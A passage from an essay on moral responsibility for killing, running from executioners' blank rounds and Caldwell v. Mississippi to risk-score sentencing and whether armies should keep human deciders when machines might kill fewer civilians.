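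These results do not show that taking part in executions causes moral disengagement. Most of the death-row staff in Osofsky's earlier interviews had chosen to work there, according to Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*. People who already thought little of the prisoners may have been more willing to join an execution team. However, support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, which suggests that the work does change people. Bandura attributes this increase to hearing victims' families describe the murders.

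The measure also counts some sincere beliefs as signs of disengagement. Someone who has thought hard about the death penalty and concluded that it is just will agree with the moral justifications, even though he may be facing what he does. One executioner told the researchers that he would stop if he felt the work went against his morals and the Bible. Staff may also have been guarded in what they said because Burl Cain, the warden of Louisiana's Angola prison, helped with the research.

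Still, some of them noticed a change in themselves that they did not like. One man said that his first execution had affected him but the next two or three had not. "It affected me that it didn't affect me," he said, much like what Jake, the Reaper sensor operator, told Lee. The executioner had strapped in or injected a man a few feet away, so being physically close to killings does not guarantee that a person will keep being affected by them.

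### Blank rounds and dummy buttons

Some prisons and armies go further and hide who caused the death. The law professor Deborah Denno, quoted in Davis Vanguard's *South Carolina's Firing Squad Execution Sparks Debate on Capital Punishment* (2025), says that early American firing squads had five volunteers, one of whom fired a blank so that no single man would feel guilty. Utah also uses five shooters and one blank, and doesn't tell the shooters who has it, according to Death Penalty News (2025). *The Pressure of Death Row* explains that in Japanese hangings, three officers press three buttons at the same moment, and only one opens the trapdoor. A caption to Kyodo News' *Japan's execution chamber* (2010) says that the authorities don't reveal which button works because of the psychological burden on the officers.

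On 5 December 2026 the American military carried out its first execution since 1961. It shot Nidal Hasan, a former Army psychiatrist who had murdered 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. The U.S. Army's *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026) says that four members of the all-volunteer firing squad fired live rounds and nine fired blanks. The Army gave no reason for the blanks and did not say whether the soldiers knew which they had. If it assigned the rifles at random and did not tell the soldiers which held blanks, each could think that he or she had probably fired a blank.

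| Method | People who fire or press | Live rounds or working buttons | Chance that a given person had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah firing squad | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| US Army firing squad, 2026 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Japanese gallows | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Idaho firing squad | 3 | 3 | 100% |

These chances apply only if the blank is assigned at random. A blank also produces less recoil than a bullet, so an experienced shooter may be able to tell which one he fired. In that case, the blank helps only shooters who would prefer not to think about which they fired.

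Even when it works, the device changes very little about what each person did. Every member of the squad agreed to help kill the prisoner and would have fired a live round. The blank only makes it uncertain whether that person caused the death, which is what agent-regret depends on. In terms of Williams's example, the shooter does not know whether he was driving the lorry or sitting beside the driver. That uncertainty may comfort him, but it gives him no reason to think he acted any better. It does not help everyone involved, either. Japanese officers also put the noose around the prisoner's neck and later wash the body, and they know they did these things themselves.

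A law making the firing squad Idaho's main method of execution took effect in July 2026. The prison department wanted to go further than using a blank round, and tried to buy a remotely operated system so that fewer staff would have to take part. A spokesman told the Prison Journalism Project that an execution was "a traumatic thing to experience". The department did not get the system. Fixler reports in *Idaho to rely on law enforcement volunteers for firing squad executions* that it decided to recruit police officers as volunteers, three of whom will each fire a live round. Only two officials will know their names.

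The head of a police union objected that his members were no better than prison guards at coping with a planned killing. He said police train to use deadly force to stop a danger, and an execution is the opposite. Idaho had relieved one group of workers by shifting the job to another. Danaher hopes machines will avoid this drawback of delegating to people. Somebody else has already decided that the prisoner will die, so relieving the executioner does him little harm, unless it allows executions that staff would otherwise refuse to carry out.

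### *Caldwell v. Mississippi*

Comforting the people who choose the sentence is more dangerous, and American law restricts it. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985). A jury had convicted Caldwell of murdering a shopkeeper during a robbery. His lawyers described his youth, family and poverty, asked for mercy, and told the jurors to face the gravity of calling for someone's death. The prosecutor replied that the jurors should not think the final decision was theirs, because the state's highest court would review a death sentence.

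The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the sentence. It held that a death sentence cannot stand if whoever imposed it had been led to believe that responsibility for deciding whether death was appropriate "rests elsewhere". Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion gives several reasons why such a belief would push jurors towards death:

- An appeal court works from a written record and presumes that the sentence was right. It is badly placed to decide whether a particular man deserves mercy, so if the jurors leave that question to the appeal court, nobody may ever answer it.
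- Jurors who are not convinced that death is right may vote for it anyway, to show how strongly they condemn the crime, because they expect a higher court to correct any mistake.
- They may realise that the higher court will review a death sentence but not a life sentence, and choose death in order to pass the decision on.
- Jurors are ordinary people with a frightening task, and many would be glad to hear that the decision is not really theirs.

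The first of these describes a responsibility gap without a machine. The jury relies on the appeal court, which defers to the jury. The same circle can arise with software if an officer approves a target because the system has checked it, and the designers release the system because an officer will check each target. Each safeguard then weakens the other, and adding another reviewer might make things worse.

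Marshall wanted jurors to feel responsible because he expected them to choose more carefully if they did, not because he worried about what shedding responsibility would do to their characters. *Caldwell* therefore supports the version of the responsibility claim that depends on better conduct, but it would not support it if jurors who felt responsible voted the same way as those who did not.

The Court later narrowed the rule in *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994). Jurors there had learned that another jury had already sentenced the defendant to death for a different murder, so they might well have felt that little depended on them. The Court upheld the sentence because the evidence had not misled them about their own role. Prosecutors may not tell jurors that the responsibility belongs to someone else, but the law does not guarantee that jurors will feel responsible.

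### What jurors say afterwards

*The Capital Jury Project*, a report on early findings from interviews with former capital jurors, found that many were unwilling to accept primary responsibility for the punishment they had chosen. Many had also made up their minds well before the sentencing phase of the trial, and many had misunderstood the judge's instructions in ways that favoured death. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Studies* summarises later work by William Bowers and others, who found that jurors often wrongly believed the law required a death sentence, leaving them, as they saw it, no decision to feel responsible for.

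Bandura, drawing on work by the psychologist Craig Haney, reports that jurors also expect appeal judges to settle the matter and doubt that the execution will ever happen. One person said, "You sit on death row and get old." Jurors therefore form, without prompting, the belief that *Caldwell* forbids prosecutors to encourage. The executioners say that the jurors decided, so everyone can attribute the decision to someone else, and each account is partly true.

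It is harder to establish whether feeling responsible changes how a juror votes. A juror who denies responsibility may have voted for death because he felt little of it. Or he may have voted for death for other reasons, been troubled by his vote, and told himself afterwards that the law had left him no choice. An interview after the trial cannot easily distinguish the two. A retiring warden whom Bandura quotes thought there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to decide which of them would carry out the sentence. He may be right, but the executions would not necessarily be fairer, because some of the murderers whom such jurors spared would deserve the sentence under the law as much as those already on death row.

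Delaware provides a rough test of whether people hold back when they bear sole responsibility for a death sentence, because the state moved the final decision from the jury to the judge. If they do, one would expect fewer death sentences after the change. Hans, Blume and colleagues, in *The Death Penalty*, analysed every capital sentencing hearing in the state from 1977 to 2007 and found that the change increased the number of death sentences, even after they controlled for differences between cases.

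Other differences between the two systems complicate the comparison. Under the old system a single juror could block a death sentence, which by itself would keep the number down. Judges could also rely on the jury's recommendation, and they see more murders than jurors do, so they may become hardened in the way executioners describe. Delaware still shows that giving a grave decision to one identifiable person is not enough to produce restraint.

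### Reasonable doubt and the fear of blood guilt

Jurors once had a stronger motive to hold back. In *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt*, the legal historian James Whitman argues that medieval and early modern Christians feared for their own souls when they judged others. According to an essay on the History News Network, Christian theology held that a judge who imposed a "blood punishment" while doubting the defendant's guilt committed a mortal sin, and that anyone in doubt had to take the safer way and not act.

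Courts found ways to make judging bearable. Some, like the English courts, moved responsibility for the verdict to a jury, so judges did not have to rely on their own opinion. Others let judges say that the law had condemned the prisoner and they had merely applied it. The guard who told Osofsky's team that it was not up to him to say yea or nay used the same defence several centuries later.

On Whitman's account, the reasonable doubt rule was another such comfort. *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* quotes him as saying that the rule was originally meant to protect "the souls of the jurors against damnation", though most people now think of it as a protection for the accused. Frightened jurors were reluctant to convict at all, and the rule reassured them that they could convict without sin as long as their doubts were not reasonable.

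In Whitman's history, theologians told judges not to judge when in doubt, so a judge's fear for his soul protected the accused. The reassurance about reasonable doubt removed some of that protection, because a juror with a small doubt could now convict with a clear conscience. Today few jurors fear hell, and the same words help the accused by reminding jurors to acquit if they are unsure. Whether reassuring a decider harms the accused therefore depends on what the decider would have done without the reassurance.

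Whitman goes further than he needs to. According to *Convictions*, The New Republic's review of his book, he claims that the rule had nothing to do with accuracy or even with protecting the innocent. That may be true of people's reasons for adopting it, but telling jurors to acquit when they had a reasonable doubt must have saved some innocent people.

Fear also protected defendants, but crudely. A juror terrified of convicting an innocent person may examine the evidence more closely, or may simply acquit everyone, including the guilty. Samuel Pillsbury, whose review essay appears in Legal History Blog's *Pillsbury on Whitman, The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2010), nevertheless sees a use for some of the old "fear and trembling" in American sentencing, where prison terms are long. He is especially concerned about mandatory sentences, in which legislators fix the punishment in advance for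 people they will never see, and the judge who does see the defendant cannot change it. Commanders who set a limit on civilian deaths for a whole campaign separate the decision from the individual case in much the same way.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges who can still choose a sentence may now have software to help them. Many American courts use programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend from facts such as age and criminal record. As with appeal courts in *Caldwell*, the question is whether the person passing sentence will feel that something else has made the decision.

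In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its workings secret. The court ruled that the score must not determine the sentence and that the judge must give other, independent reasons for it. Judges therefore have to present the decision as their own. A judge could still choose a sentence because of the score and find the other reasons afterwards, just as a juror can.

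Judges follow the scores only in part. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of them in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences than before, and those with low scores received shorter ones. But judges often departed from the software's advice, especially for young defendants, whom they tend to treat leniently even though the software tends to rate them as risky. These judges were evidently still considering what a young person deserves, which a forecast of reoffending does not measure. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending.

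None of this shows how responsible the judges felt, and there is little direct evidence on that. The most relevant results from 2025 and 2026 come from Salatino's cadets and Nyilasy's volunteers, who were not judges. Even before the software, judges seldom decided alone, because probation officers have long written reports for them. If a score replaces the probation officer's opinion, the judge might feel more responsible, as Nyilasy's volunteers did when their partner was an AI instead of a human. If the score is added to the officer's report, the judge might feel less responsible, as the cadets did.

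A score can also protect a judge from blame, whatever she feels. If she releases a man with a low score and he kills someone, she can point to the score. If his score was high, she can't, and she will know this when she sentences him. As with reasonable doubt, this comfort could help some defendants and hurt others, because a judge worried about her reputation has a reason to be more lenient when the score is low and harsher when it is high.

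### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judges and jurors on the grounds of democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, anyone who judges others should be open to being judged in turn. Jurors who convict a neighbour today know they could be defendants next year. That gives the verdict a sense of "there but for the grace of God" and makes it something citizens do to one another as equals. A machine can never stand trial, so it cannot judge on these terms. The argument does not depend on how human judges and jurors feel or how well they decide, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept that machines may come to make fewer mistakes than people.

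This requirement differs from Heyns's. A juror could meet it and still be untroubled after a death sentence, because it depends on her position rather than her feelings. It also explains why many people would object to a panel of brilliant foreign experts with immunity from prosecution deciding who goes to prison, which a concern for accuracy does not explain.

In practice the roles are often hard to reverse. A wealthy judge is unlikely to face a murder charge, and courts remove people who firmly oppose the death penalty from capital juries. The requirement fits war even less well. The officer at the console and the man with the van are not fellow citizens who govern themselves together, and he has no way to target her from a screen of his own.

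A defendant might also reply that he would rather have the right verdict. Suppose that juries convict 3 of every 100 innocent defendants and a machine would convict 1. An innocent defendant would be foolish to choose the jury for the sake of equality. A juror who truly imagined herself in the dock would also choose the machine, so the exercise that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson recommend seems to favour it. They could answer that all citizens share in equality, and that one defendant's preference cannot settle how a democracy should judge. But on these figures, keeping juries for that reason would convict two more of every 100 innocent defendants, which is a lot to ask of them.

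The reply from accuracy is strongest for verdicts, where there is a fact to get right, and weaker for sentences. Once a jury has convicted a man, no fact settles whether he should serve eight years or twelve, or whether he should live. He may not want accuracy either, since an accurate judgement of what he deserves could be harsh. Caldwell's lawyers asked the jury for mercy; they did not argue that death would be a mistake in the way that convicting the wrong man is. They needed to ask someone who was free to grant mercy and knew that the decision was hers.

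## Whether preserving human agency can justify more deaths

War can present a choice like the one between a jury and a more accurate machine. In the workshop case, the officer and the weapon were equally accurate, so having her decide caused no extra deaths. Suppose instead that an army's human deciders kill 100 civilians a year, by mistake or as a side effect of attacks on fighters, and that machines making the same decisions would kill 80. Keeping the human deciders would then mean 20 more civilian deaths a year. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

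Someone who still wants human deciders can argue that human judgement saves at least 20 lives in some other way, or that it is worth having even if it does not.

### The break-even sum

Suppose that people who have kept their moral skill would avert a disaster that machines would not, such as a software fault that makes every weapon in the fleet treat ambulances as troop carriers. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people and has a 2% chance of happening in any year, keeping human deciders saves an average of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 lives a year, which equals the 20 lives a year lost by keeping them. If the chance is 3%, human deciders save an average of 30 lives a year, and if it is 1%, they save 10.

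The break-even chance is the number of extra civilians human deciders kill each year divided by the number of people the disaster would kill.

| Civilians machines would kill each year, against 100 for humans | Disaster kills 200 | Disaster kills 1,000 | Disaster kills 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 80 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |

The table assumes that human deciders would stop every such disaster. If they stopped only one in four, each break-even chance would quadruple, from 2% to 8% in the main example. People also cause disasters that machines might not, such as the My Lai massacre. If keeping human deciders added a 1% yearly chance of a massacre that killed 400 people, it would add an average of 4 deaths a year and raise the break-even chance in the main example from 2% to 2.4%.

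An army that automates today still has many officers who have made such decisions for years, so the risk from lost judgement starts near zero and grows as they retire. Suppose this risk grows steadily from zero to 4% over 20 years. Keeping human deciders would then lead to 400 extra deaths over the whole period and prevent about 400, but in the first ten years it would lead to 200 and prevent only about 100. An army might therefore automate now and bring back human deciders later, if it could still find people able to train them.

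Researchers could estimate some of these figures. They could measure the gap between 100 and 80 by giving officers and machines the same recorded cases and comparing their answers with what investigators later found on the ground. They could estimate how many disasters people would stop by planting a fault in targeting software during an exercise and counting the officers who refuse to follow the software. Holbrook's experiment was a crude version of this, and most of his volunteers deferred to the robot when it disagreed with them. It is also uncertain whether officers would lose the necessary skill, because the Polish and Norwegian studies of endoscopists had conflicting results.

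The yearly chance of a disaster is much harder to estimate. An army that faces a 2% risk every year has about an even chance of getting through 34 years without a disaster, so it would need decades of experience to tell a 1% risk from a 3% one. Records of near misses would be a better guide, if armies kept them honestly. For now, the calculation is mainly useful for showing what someone would have to believe. Anyone who thinks that human judgement prevents at least as many deaths as it adds in this example has to expect it to prevent a thousand deaths about once every fifty years.

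The gap might also change as machines improve. Riesen, on the Blog of the APA, argues that an autonomous weapon can act cautiously because nothing of direct moral importance is lost if the enemy destroys it. An army could require stronger evidence that a target is legitimate before the weapon fires, or have it use non-lethal force where a soldier would have to shoot. He mentions the engineer John Canning's hope of building a "dream machine" that attacks weapons instead of people, and so could disarm a frightened civilian without killing him. But Riesen accepts that his argument for non-lethal force applies equally to remotely controlled machines. The officer at the console is also in no danger, so she too could wait longer before firing. This kind of caution could lower both death tolls without widening the gap between them.

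### Objections meant to hold whatever the numbers

Someone who values human agency in itself can favor keeping human deciders even if more people die as a result. Heyns takes the strongest form of this position. He asks his readers to assume that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war and would save lives overall, and says that we would still need to ask whether letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong. If it is, he calls this an "overriding consideration", and nothing else could justify using the weapons, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate". On this view, the army should keep its human deciders whether doing so leads to 20 more deaths a year or 99.

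Heyns stated the claim conditionally and recommended national moratoria and a panel of experts instead of an immediate permanent ban, so he may have thought the question was still open. His argument about internalising the loss of each life does not settle it. To the extent that the argument rests on preventing future wars, it appeals to a benefit that enough deaths could outweigh, so it cannot support an objection that holds whatever the consequences.

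Heyns also warns against judging machines by the legal minimum for soldiers. People sometimes fall below that minimum, but they can also exceed it by showing "some measure of grace and compassion", which a machine built only to meet the minimum cannot do. The example counts only civilians. If officers also spared 30 enemy fighters a year whom the machines would lawfully kill, the machines would save 20 civilians but kill 30 more fighters, and someone who counted every life equally would prefer the officers.

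The philosopher Maciek Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, rejects such appeals to mercy. He argues that it is morally unacceptable to endanger other people, including civilians, by going beyond the law to benefit enemy fighters. He is right about a fighter who will attack a village the next day, but not about one who is about to desert. Scharre's team spared the girl with the goats and had to fight their way off the mountain, and few people think they should have shot her. In any case, the lives of spared fighters are a consequence of human agency, so they count in the total of lives saved and lost and give no reason to value agency in itself.

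Vallor's claim is weaker than Heyns's and easier to defend. She accepts that any moral assessment of these weapons must consider a fall in civilian casualties, but says that "the consequentialist equation cannot be the whole story", because the loss of moral skill matters too. She therefore gives moral skill some weight against lives saved, but does not say how much.

Suppose that 500 officers in the example share the work of approving strikes. One civilian then dies each year for every 25 officers whose moral skill the army preserves. Vallor could fairly reply that moral skill and human lives have no common scale, and Danaher and Williams think this is true of many values. But the army still has to choose. If it keeps its officers for the sake of their skill alone, it in effect treats the skill of 25 people as worth at least one stranger's life each year.

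### Who pays for the decider's character

If an officer approves a strike that kills the family next door to the workshop, and a machine would have spared them, the family gets nothing in return. Preserving the officer's moral agency benefits her and her country, but the people who die live in another country and had no say. This makes the case for human deciders harder to defend in war than in court, because citizens who insist on human targeting usually take on no risk themselves, whereas those who insist on juries accept a risk of wrongful conviction for themselves as well as for others.

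Vallor thinks military virtue also protects civilians. If so, the figures should already include that benefit, either as fewer than 100 deaths or as a disaster that officers avert. Adding it to the value of virtue in itself would count it twice.

Williams, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, examines a related accusation against people who refuse to do something detestable even though refusing will lead to a worse result. In one of his cases, a man must either kill someone himself or let others shoot that person and several more. If he refuses, a critic may say that he cares more about keeping his hands clean than about the people who die. Williams calls this the charge of moral self-indulgence and asks what would have to be true of the man for it to be fair.

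Williams thinks a person is morally self-indulgent when his concern is directed at himself, and that doing less good than he could have is not enough to make him so. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. A man might do something reckless out of love for Isolde, or because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan. Even someone devoted to maximising everyone's welfare can be self-indulgent if his real concern is being that sort of person.

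The charge seems to fit the case for human deciders unusually well, because that case is openly about the decider's character. If the officer wants to decide on the strike herself because she doubts that the machine will notice the neighbours, she is concerned for them. But if she knows that the machine is more likely to spare them, and still insists on deciding so that she remains a person who makes such decisions, she is concerned for herself. Scharre asks what sort of people we would be if we handed over the responsibility, and the same charge could be made against a whole society that reasons this way. In his defence, someone who worries about the character of his fellow citizens is at least worrying about other people, though not about the people who die.

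Williams adds that the charge of self-indulgence is weaker if the person himself suffers for his choice. A man who dies doing what he takes to be his duty may be foolish, but he is not usually self-indulgent. The officer may suffer too, since some drone crews are troubled for years by what they did. But the neighbours suffer far more, and she might have spared them and herself by letting the machine decide.

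Williams was defending people who refuse, but part of his defence helps the other side. He argues that nobody can have a deep and admirable disposition and also act for the best on every occasion. Deeply loyal or compassionate people will sometimes reach the wrong answer about what to do, but he thinks we should still want such people in the world. We also cannot train them to set their feelings aside whenever a calculation favours a different act, because the feelings would not survive. An army that wants its officers to hate killing bystanders therefore cannot expect them to disregard that hatred whenever software has a better record.

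This explains why we should be slow to condemn an officer whose conscience leads to a worse result. It does less to justify the army's policy, because the army is choosing who will make thousands of decisions, not acting as a person with a settled character. It can ask beforehand what harm that choice will do and to whom. Williams was also writing about people who refuse to do something terrible themselves. An officer who reasoned that way would be more likely to leave the job, whereas someone who insists on keeping human deciders wants a person to make the decision to kill, although fewer people would die if a machine made it.

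### Nagel's reply

Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, gives a different answer to the charge of self-indulgence. Writing during the Vietnam War, he defends what he calls absolutism, the view that there are things nobody may do to another person even to prevent something worse. He denies that such restrictions come from a duty to keep oneself morally pure. If committing murder makes the murderer impure, murder must already be wrong, so the impurity cannot be the basic reason against it. He also thinks the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity for a good cause makes no sense, because a person whose act is justified has kept their integrity.

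Nagel's reply defends moral restrictions, but it also makes them hard to base on the decider's character. By the same reasoning, the basic objection to delegating killing cannot be that it makes us worse people. Delegation would first have to be wrong for some other reason, which may have nothing to do with the decider.

Nagel's own account of the restrictions is about the victim. He thinks a hostile act must respond to something about the person attacked and treat him as someone who could recognise himself as its object. Otherwise it takes on "the character of a purely bureaucratic operation". Sparrow uses this idea to argue against autonomous weapons, and the resulting dispute is about what an army owes the people it attacks. Skerker and colleagues answer that Nagel was concerned with how an attacker treats people, and that a sophisticated weapon that attacked only those who were fighting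 could meet his condition, perhaps better than soldiers who often hit bystanders.

Nagel's restriction also forbids neither choice in the example. On his account, an absolutist must never commit murder but need not do whatever it takes to stop other murders from happening, and by murder he means deliberately killing harmless people. The civilians in the example die by mistake or as a side effect, whether 100 die or 80. Where no absolute prohibition applies, Nagel expects even an absolutist to try to minimise evil, so the absolutist has reason to choose the machines unless delegation is itself prohibited.

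Nagel tentatively suggests asking whether an attacker could justify his act to its victim. A rescuer can tell a man on a sinking ship, "I have to leave you to save the others," but a torturer cannot say anything comparable to his prisoner. An army could similarly try to justify a strike to the widow of a man who died in it. If a machine killed him, the army could say that machines make fewer mistakes than people and that it was trying to protect people like him. If an officer killed him, the army would have to say that it wanted its officers to keep using their judgement even though a machine would have been more likely to spare him, and it is hard to imagine anyone saying that to her.

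The 80 people whom machines kill need not be among the 100 whom officers would have killed, which complicates the test. The machines might spare 50 of those 100 and kill 30 people whom the officers would have spared. The families of those 30 could say that they lost someone because of the switch to machines. But nobody could have known in advance who would be in which group. If a million civilians live in the area and all face similar risks, the switch lowers each person's yearly chance of being killed from 100 in a million to 80 in a million, and the army could have offered everyone that reason beforehand.

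### Constraints with a threshold

Skerker and colleagues say that if delegating a decision to kill is wrong in itself, this counts against autonomous weapons even where they give the best results. They take no position on whether this objection should prevail over saving lives. Heyns thinks it always should. Nagel would keep to an absolute restriction unless the reasons for breaking it are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". When the reasons are that strong, a person may have no choice but to do something terrible, but that does not make it all right. Nagel thinks people can face situations where everything they could do is wrong.

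With a threshold, the army would keep its human deciders while they caused few extra civilian deaths and replace them once they caused too many. The threshold is hard to set. Suppose it is 50 extra deaths a year. If officers would kill 100 civilians a year and machines 80, the army keeps its officers. If the war grows to five times the size, officers would kill 500 and machines 400, and the 100 extra deaths pass the threshold, although each individual act of delegation is no more or less wrong than before. The army could instead use a proportion, and replace its officers only if machines would at least halve civilian deaths. But if officers would kill 10,000 civilians and machines 5,100, the army would then keep its officers even though 4,900 more civilians would die.

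An arbitrary line can still be better than none, as with speed limits. More importantly, Nagel's high threshold applies to murder and torture. Letting a more accurate machine carry out a lawful attack would be a much smaller wrong, if it is a wrong at all, so it should take much less to justify. Saving 20 lives every year may well be enough.

Nagel's other condition, certainty, gives more support to human deciders. The figure of 80 would be a forecast from tests, but the enemy would try to confuse the machines, and the next war might be fought in a city that looks nothing like the test range. If the estimate is anywhere from 60 to 120, the army cannot be confident that the machines would save anyone. That uncertainty is a good reason to wait, but it would no longer apply if the machines also killed fewer people in actual use.

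### Keeping some decisions human

Vallor proposes that armies automate only where human judgement is "consistently and gravely inadequate" and leads to morally intolerable errors. Stopping an incoming missile probably qualifies, because a person is too slow. Approving the strike on the workshop probably does not, because the officers in the example are not obviously incompetent, even though they kill a quarter more civilians than the machines would. If Vallor's rule keeps them in place, all 20 avoidable deaths still happen each year. If those deaths were intolerable simply because they were avoidable, any advantage in accuracy would justify automation, and the rule would no longer protect moral skill.

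As a compromise, the army could leave one in ten decisions to people. If those decisions were typical of the rest, officers would kill 10 civilians a year and machines 72, for a total of 82. This would preserve some human judgement with 2 more deaths a year than full automation, instead of 20 more.

Whether this would preserve the skill depends on how the army divided the remaining decisions among its officers. Suppose 50 officers used to make 1,000 decisions a year, or 20 each, and only 100 are now left for people. The army could give every officer 2 a year, which may be too few to learn from, or it could give 5 officers 20 each and let the others lose the skill. Five experts might be enough to train successors and notice when the machines go wrong, but they could not take over if the machines failed. The army would also have to leave people some of the difficult cases, because they would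 learn little from the easy ones. It might be tempted to give them only easy cases, where mistakes are rare.

Alternatively, all 50 officers could judge every case they used to judge, without seeing the machine's answer, while the army acts on the officer's answer in a randomly chosen tenth of cases. This would still lead to about 2 more deaths. Each officer would get as much practice as before, and because any answer might be acted on, this partly meets Vallor's complaint that simulations lack moral gravity. The weakness is that an officer who knows her answer probably won't be used can tell herself that it wasn't. Firing squads rely on the same doubt when one rifle is loaded with a blank.

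Two deaths a year still need a justification. One comparison is with teaching hospitals, where trainee surgeons operate on some patients who would do better with a senior surgeon. People accept this partly because patients can refuse, a senior surgeon is usually there to step in, and today's patients have benefited from surgeons who trained on earlier ones. Civilians near a target cannot refuse, and most of them will never benefit from the attacking side having better officers.

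If an army wants human deciders for the good of its own people, it seems fairer for the army to bear the burden than for civilians to, and it could do so by attacking less. If officers would kill about 100 civilians in 1,000 strikes a year and machines would kill about 80, the army could keep all its human deciders and kill no more civilians than the machines would by giving up 200 typical strikes a year, or a smaller number of the most dangerous ones. This would weaken its own war effort, and some of the fighters it left alone would go on to kill people. A critic could also say that the army should use machines and attack less, since machines would kill only about 64 civilians in 800 strikes. But giving up strikes would at least show how much the army valued its officers' moral agency when it had to bear the burden itself.

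The army could also use officers and machines together. Vallor suggests using AI to point out morally important features of a battlefield, or to show soldiers how well their past decisions matched standards of honour and restraint. A stricter version would let the officer decide first and then allow a machine to block the strike. If the machine blocked strikes that would have caused 30 of the 100 deaths, the total would fall to 70, compared with 80 for machines alone, so keeping the officer would save lives. Nobody can assume that it would work so well. The officer might become careless because she expects the machine to catch her mistakes, and the machine would block some justified strikes. But the army has to trade lives for agency only if adding a person makes the result worse, and it should find out whether that is true before it accepts the trade.

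### What the public would accept

Political scientists have tested whether opposition to autonomous weapons depends on what people expect the weapons to do. Charli Carpenter's early survey found widespread opposition in principle. Michael Horowitz thought that answers to a question asked without context might not last, so he ran experiments on how the arguments people were likely to hear in politics would change their views. He discusses them in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that all of his scenarios except the baseline favoured the weapons. He had left out the concerns that her own respondents had raised, such as civilian deaths and robots going haywire.

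Later experiments examined one of those concerns, the risk of error. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), a survey experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes toward autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone people believed them to be compared with weapons under human control. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

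These results suggest that people oppose machine deciders partly because they expect machines to make mistakes. Someone who changes his mind on learning that machines make fewer errors was not willing to accept 20 more deaths to keep a human decider. The results do not show that everyone is like this, because the average can change even if many people's views do not. A more direct test would give people the figures of 100 and 80 deaths, then change the second until they changed their answer. Those who still preferred human deciders when machines would kill only one civilian would agree with Heyns, and the other answers would show roughly how many extra deaths each person would accept to keep a human decider.

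Public opinion has some legal standing here. Heyns points to the Martens Clause, a long-standing rule of the laws of war that appeals to humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Even so, a poll could not settle the moral question, because a majority can share an intuition without having a good reason for it. Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed about which facts to give respondents, and a result that depends so much on the facts supplied is a poor guide to principle. The respondents were also not chosen for living near likely targets, and people who face the risk might answer differently. Sparrow cited polls to support his view that the weapons are evil in themselves. In reply, Skerker and colleagues do not dismiss such data as irrelevant, but they want them critically examined before anyone treats them as decisive.

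### Who has to prove what

Zając thinks that the academic debate is deadlocked and that armies will decide whether to use autonomous weapons before philosophers agree, so he divides the burden of proof between supporters and opponents. Supporters of a weapon have to show that it can comply with the laws of war, through rigorous tests of each design in realistic conditions. He suspects that many designs based on machine learning would fail. Opponents bear the burden on every other issue, because they are asking governments to give up a weapon that might protect their citizens. He says this would be a serious sacrifice for countries such as Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea.

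Zając sets two conditions for reasons to oppose autonomous weapons. They must appeal to values as widely accepted as national defence, and they must apply to other weapons too. He objects, for example, to asking whether a soldier can use an autonomous weapon honourably when nobody asks this about other weapons. He finds the arguments that do not depend on consequences the weakest. The objection that delegation erodes moral skill, if that skill is valued for its own sake, would probably meet neither condition. The claim that delegation will eventually cause a disaster might meet both if someone could supply the evidence.

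His division of the work is sensible, but his first condition is too strict. Nagel recalls that all sides in the Second World War deliberately bombed civilians, and that many people came to accept this. A critic at the time would have been right to object, even without a consensus against the bombing. A government's duty to defend its citizens also does not oblige it to take every military advantage, since the laws of war already forbid some effective weapons.

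Zając's best example of a lawful autonomous weapon is a drone that fights enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Everyone in that airspace is a combatant, and pilots in long-range air combat have no practical way to surrender, so he sees no way for the drone to break the law there if it works as intended. The objection about who would bear the extra deaths is also weakest in this case. A country that insisted on human pilots would put no civilians there at risk. The extra deaths would mostly be among its own aircrew, who chose the job and belong to the society whose moral character the policy is meant to protect.

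The workshop is different, because a family lives next door. Under Zając's rules, the machine's supporters would first have to prove that it would kill 80 civilians where officers kill 100. If they did, those who wanted to keep the officer would have to show that her judgement prevents enough deaths elsewhere, or find a way for someone other than the neighbours to bear the harm.
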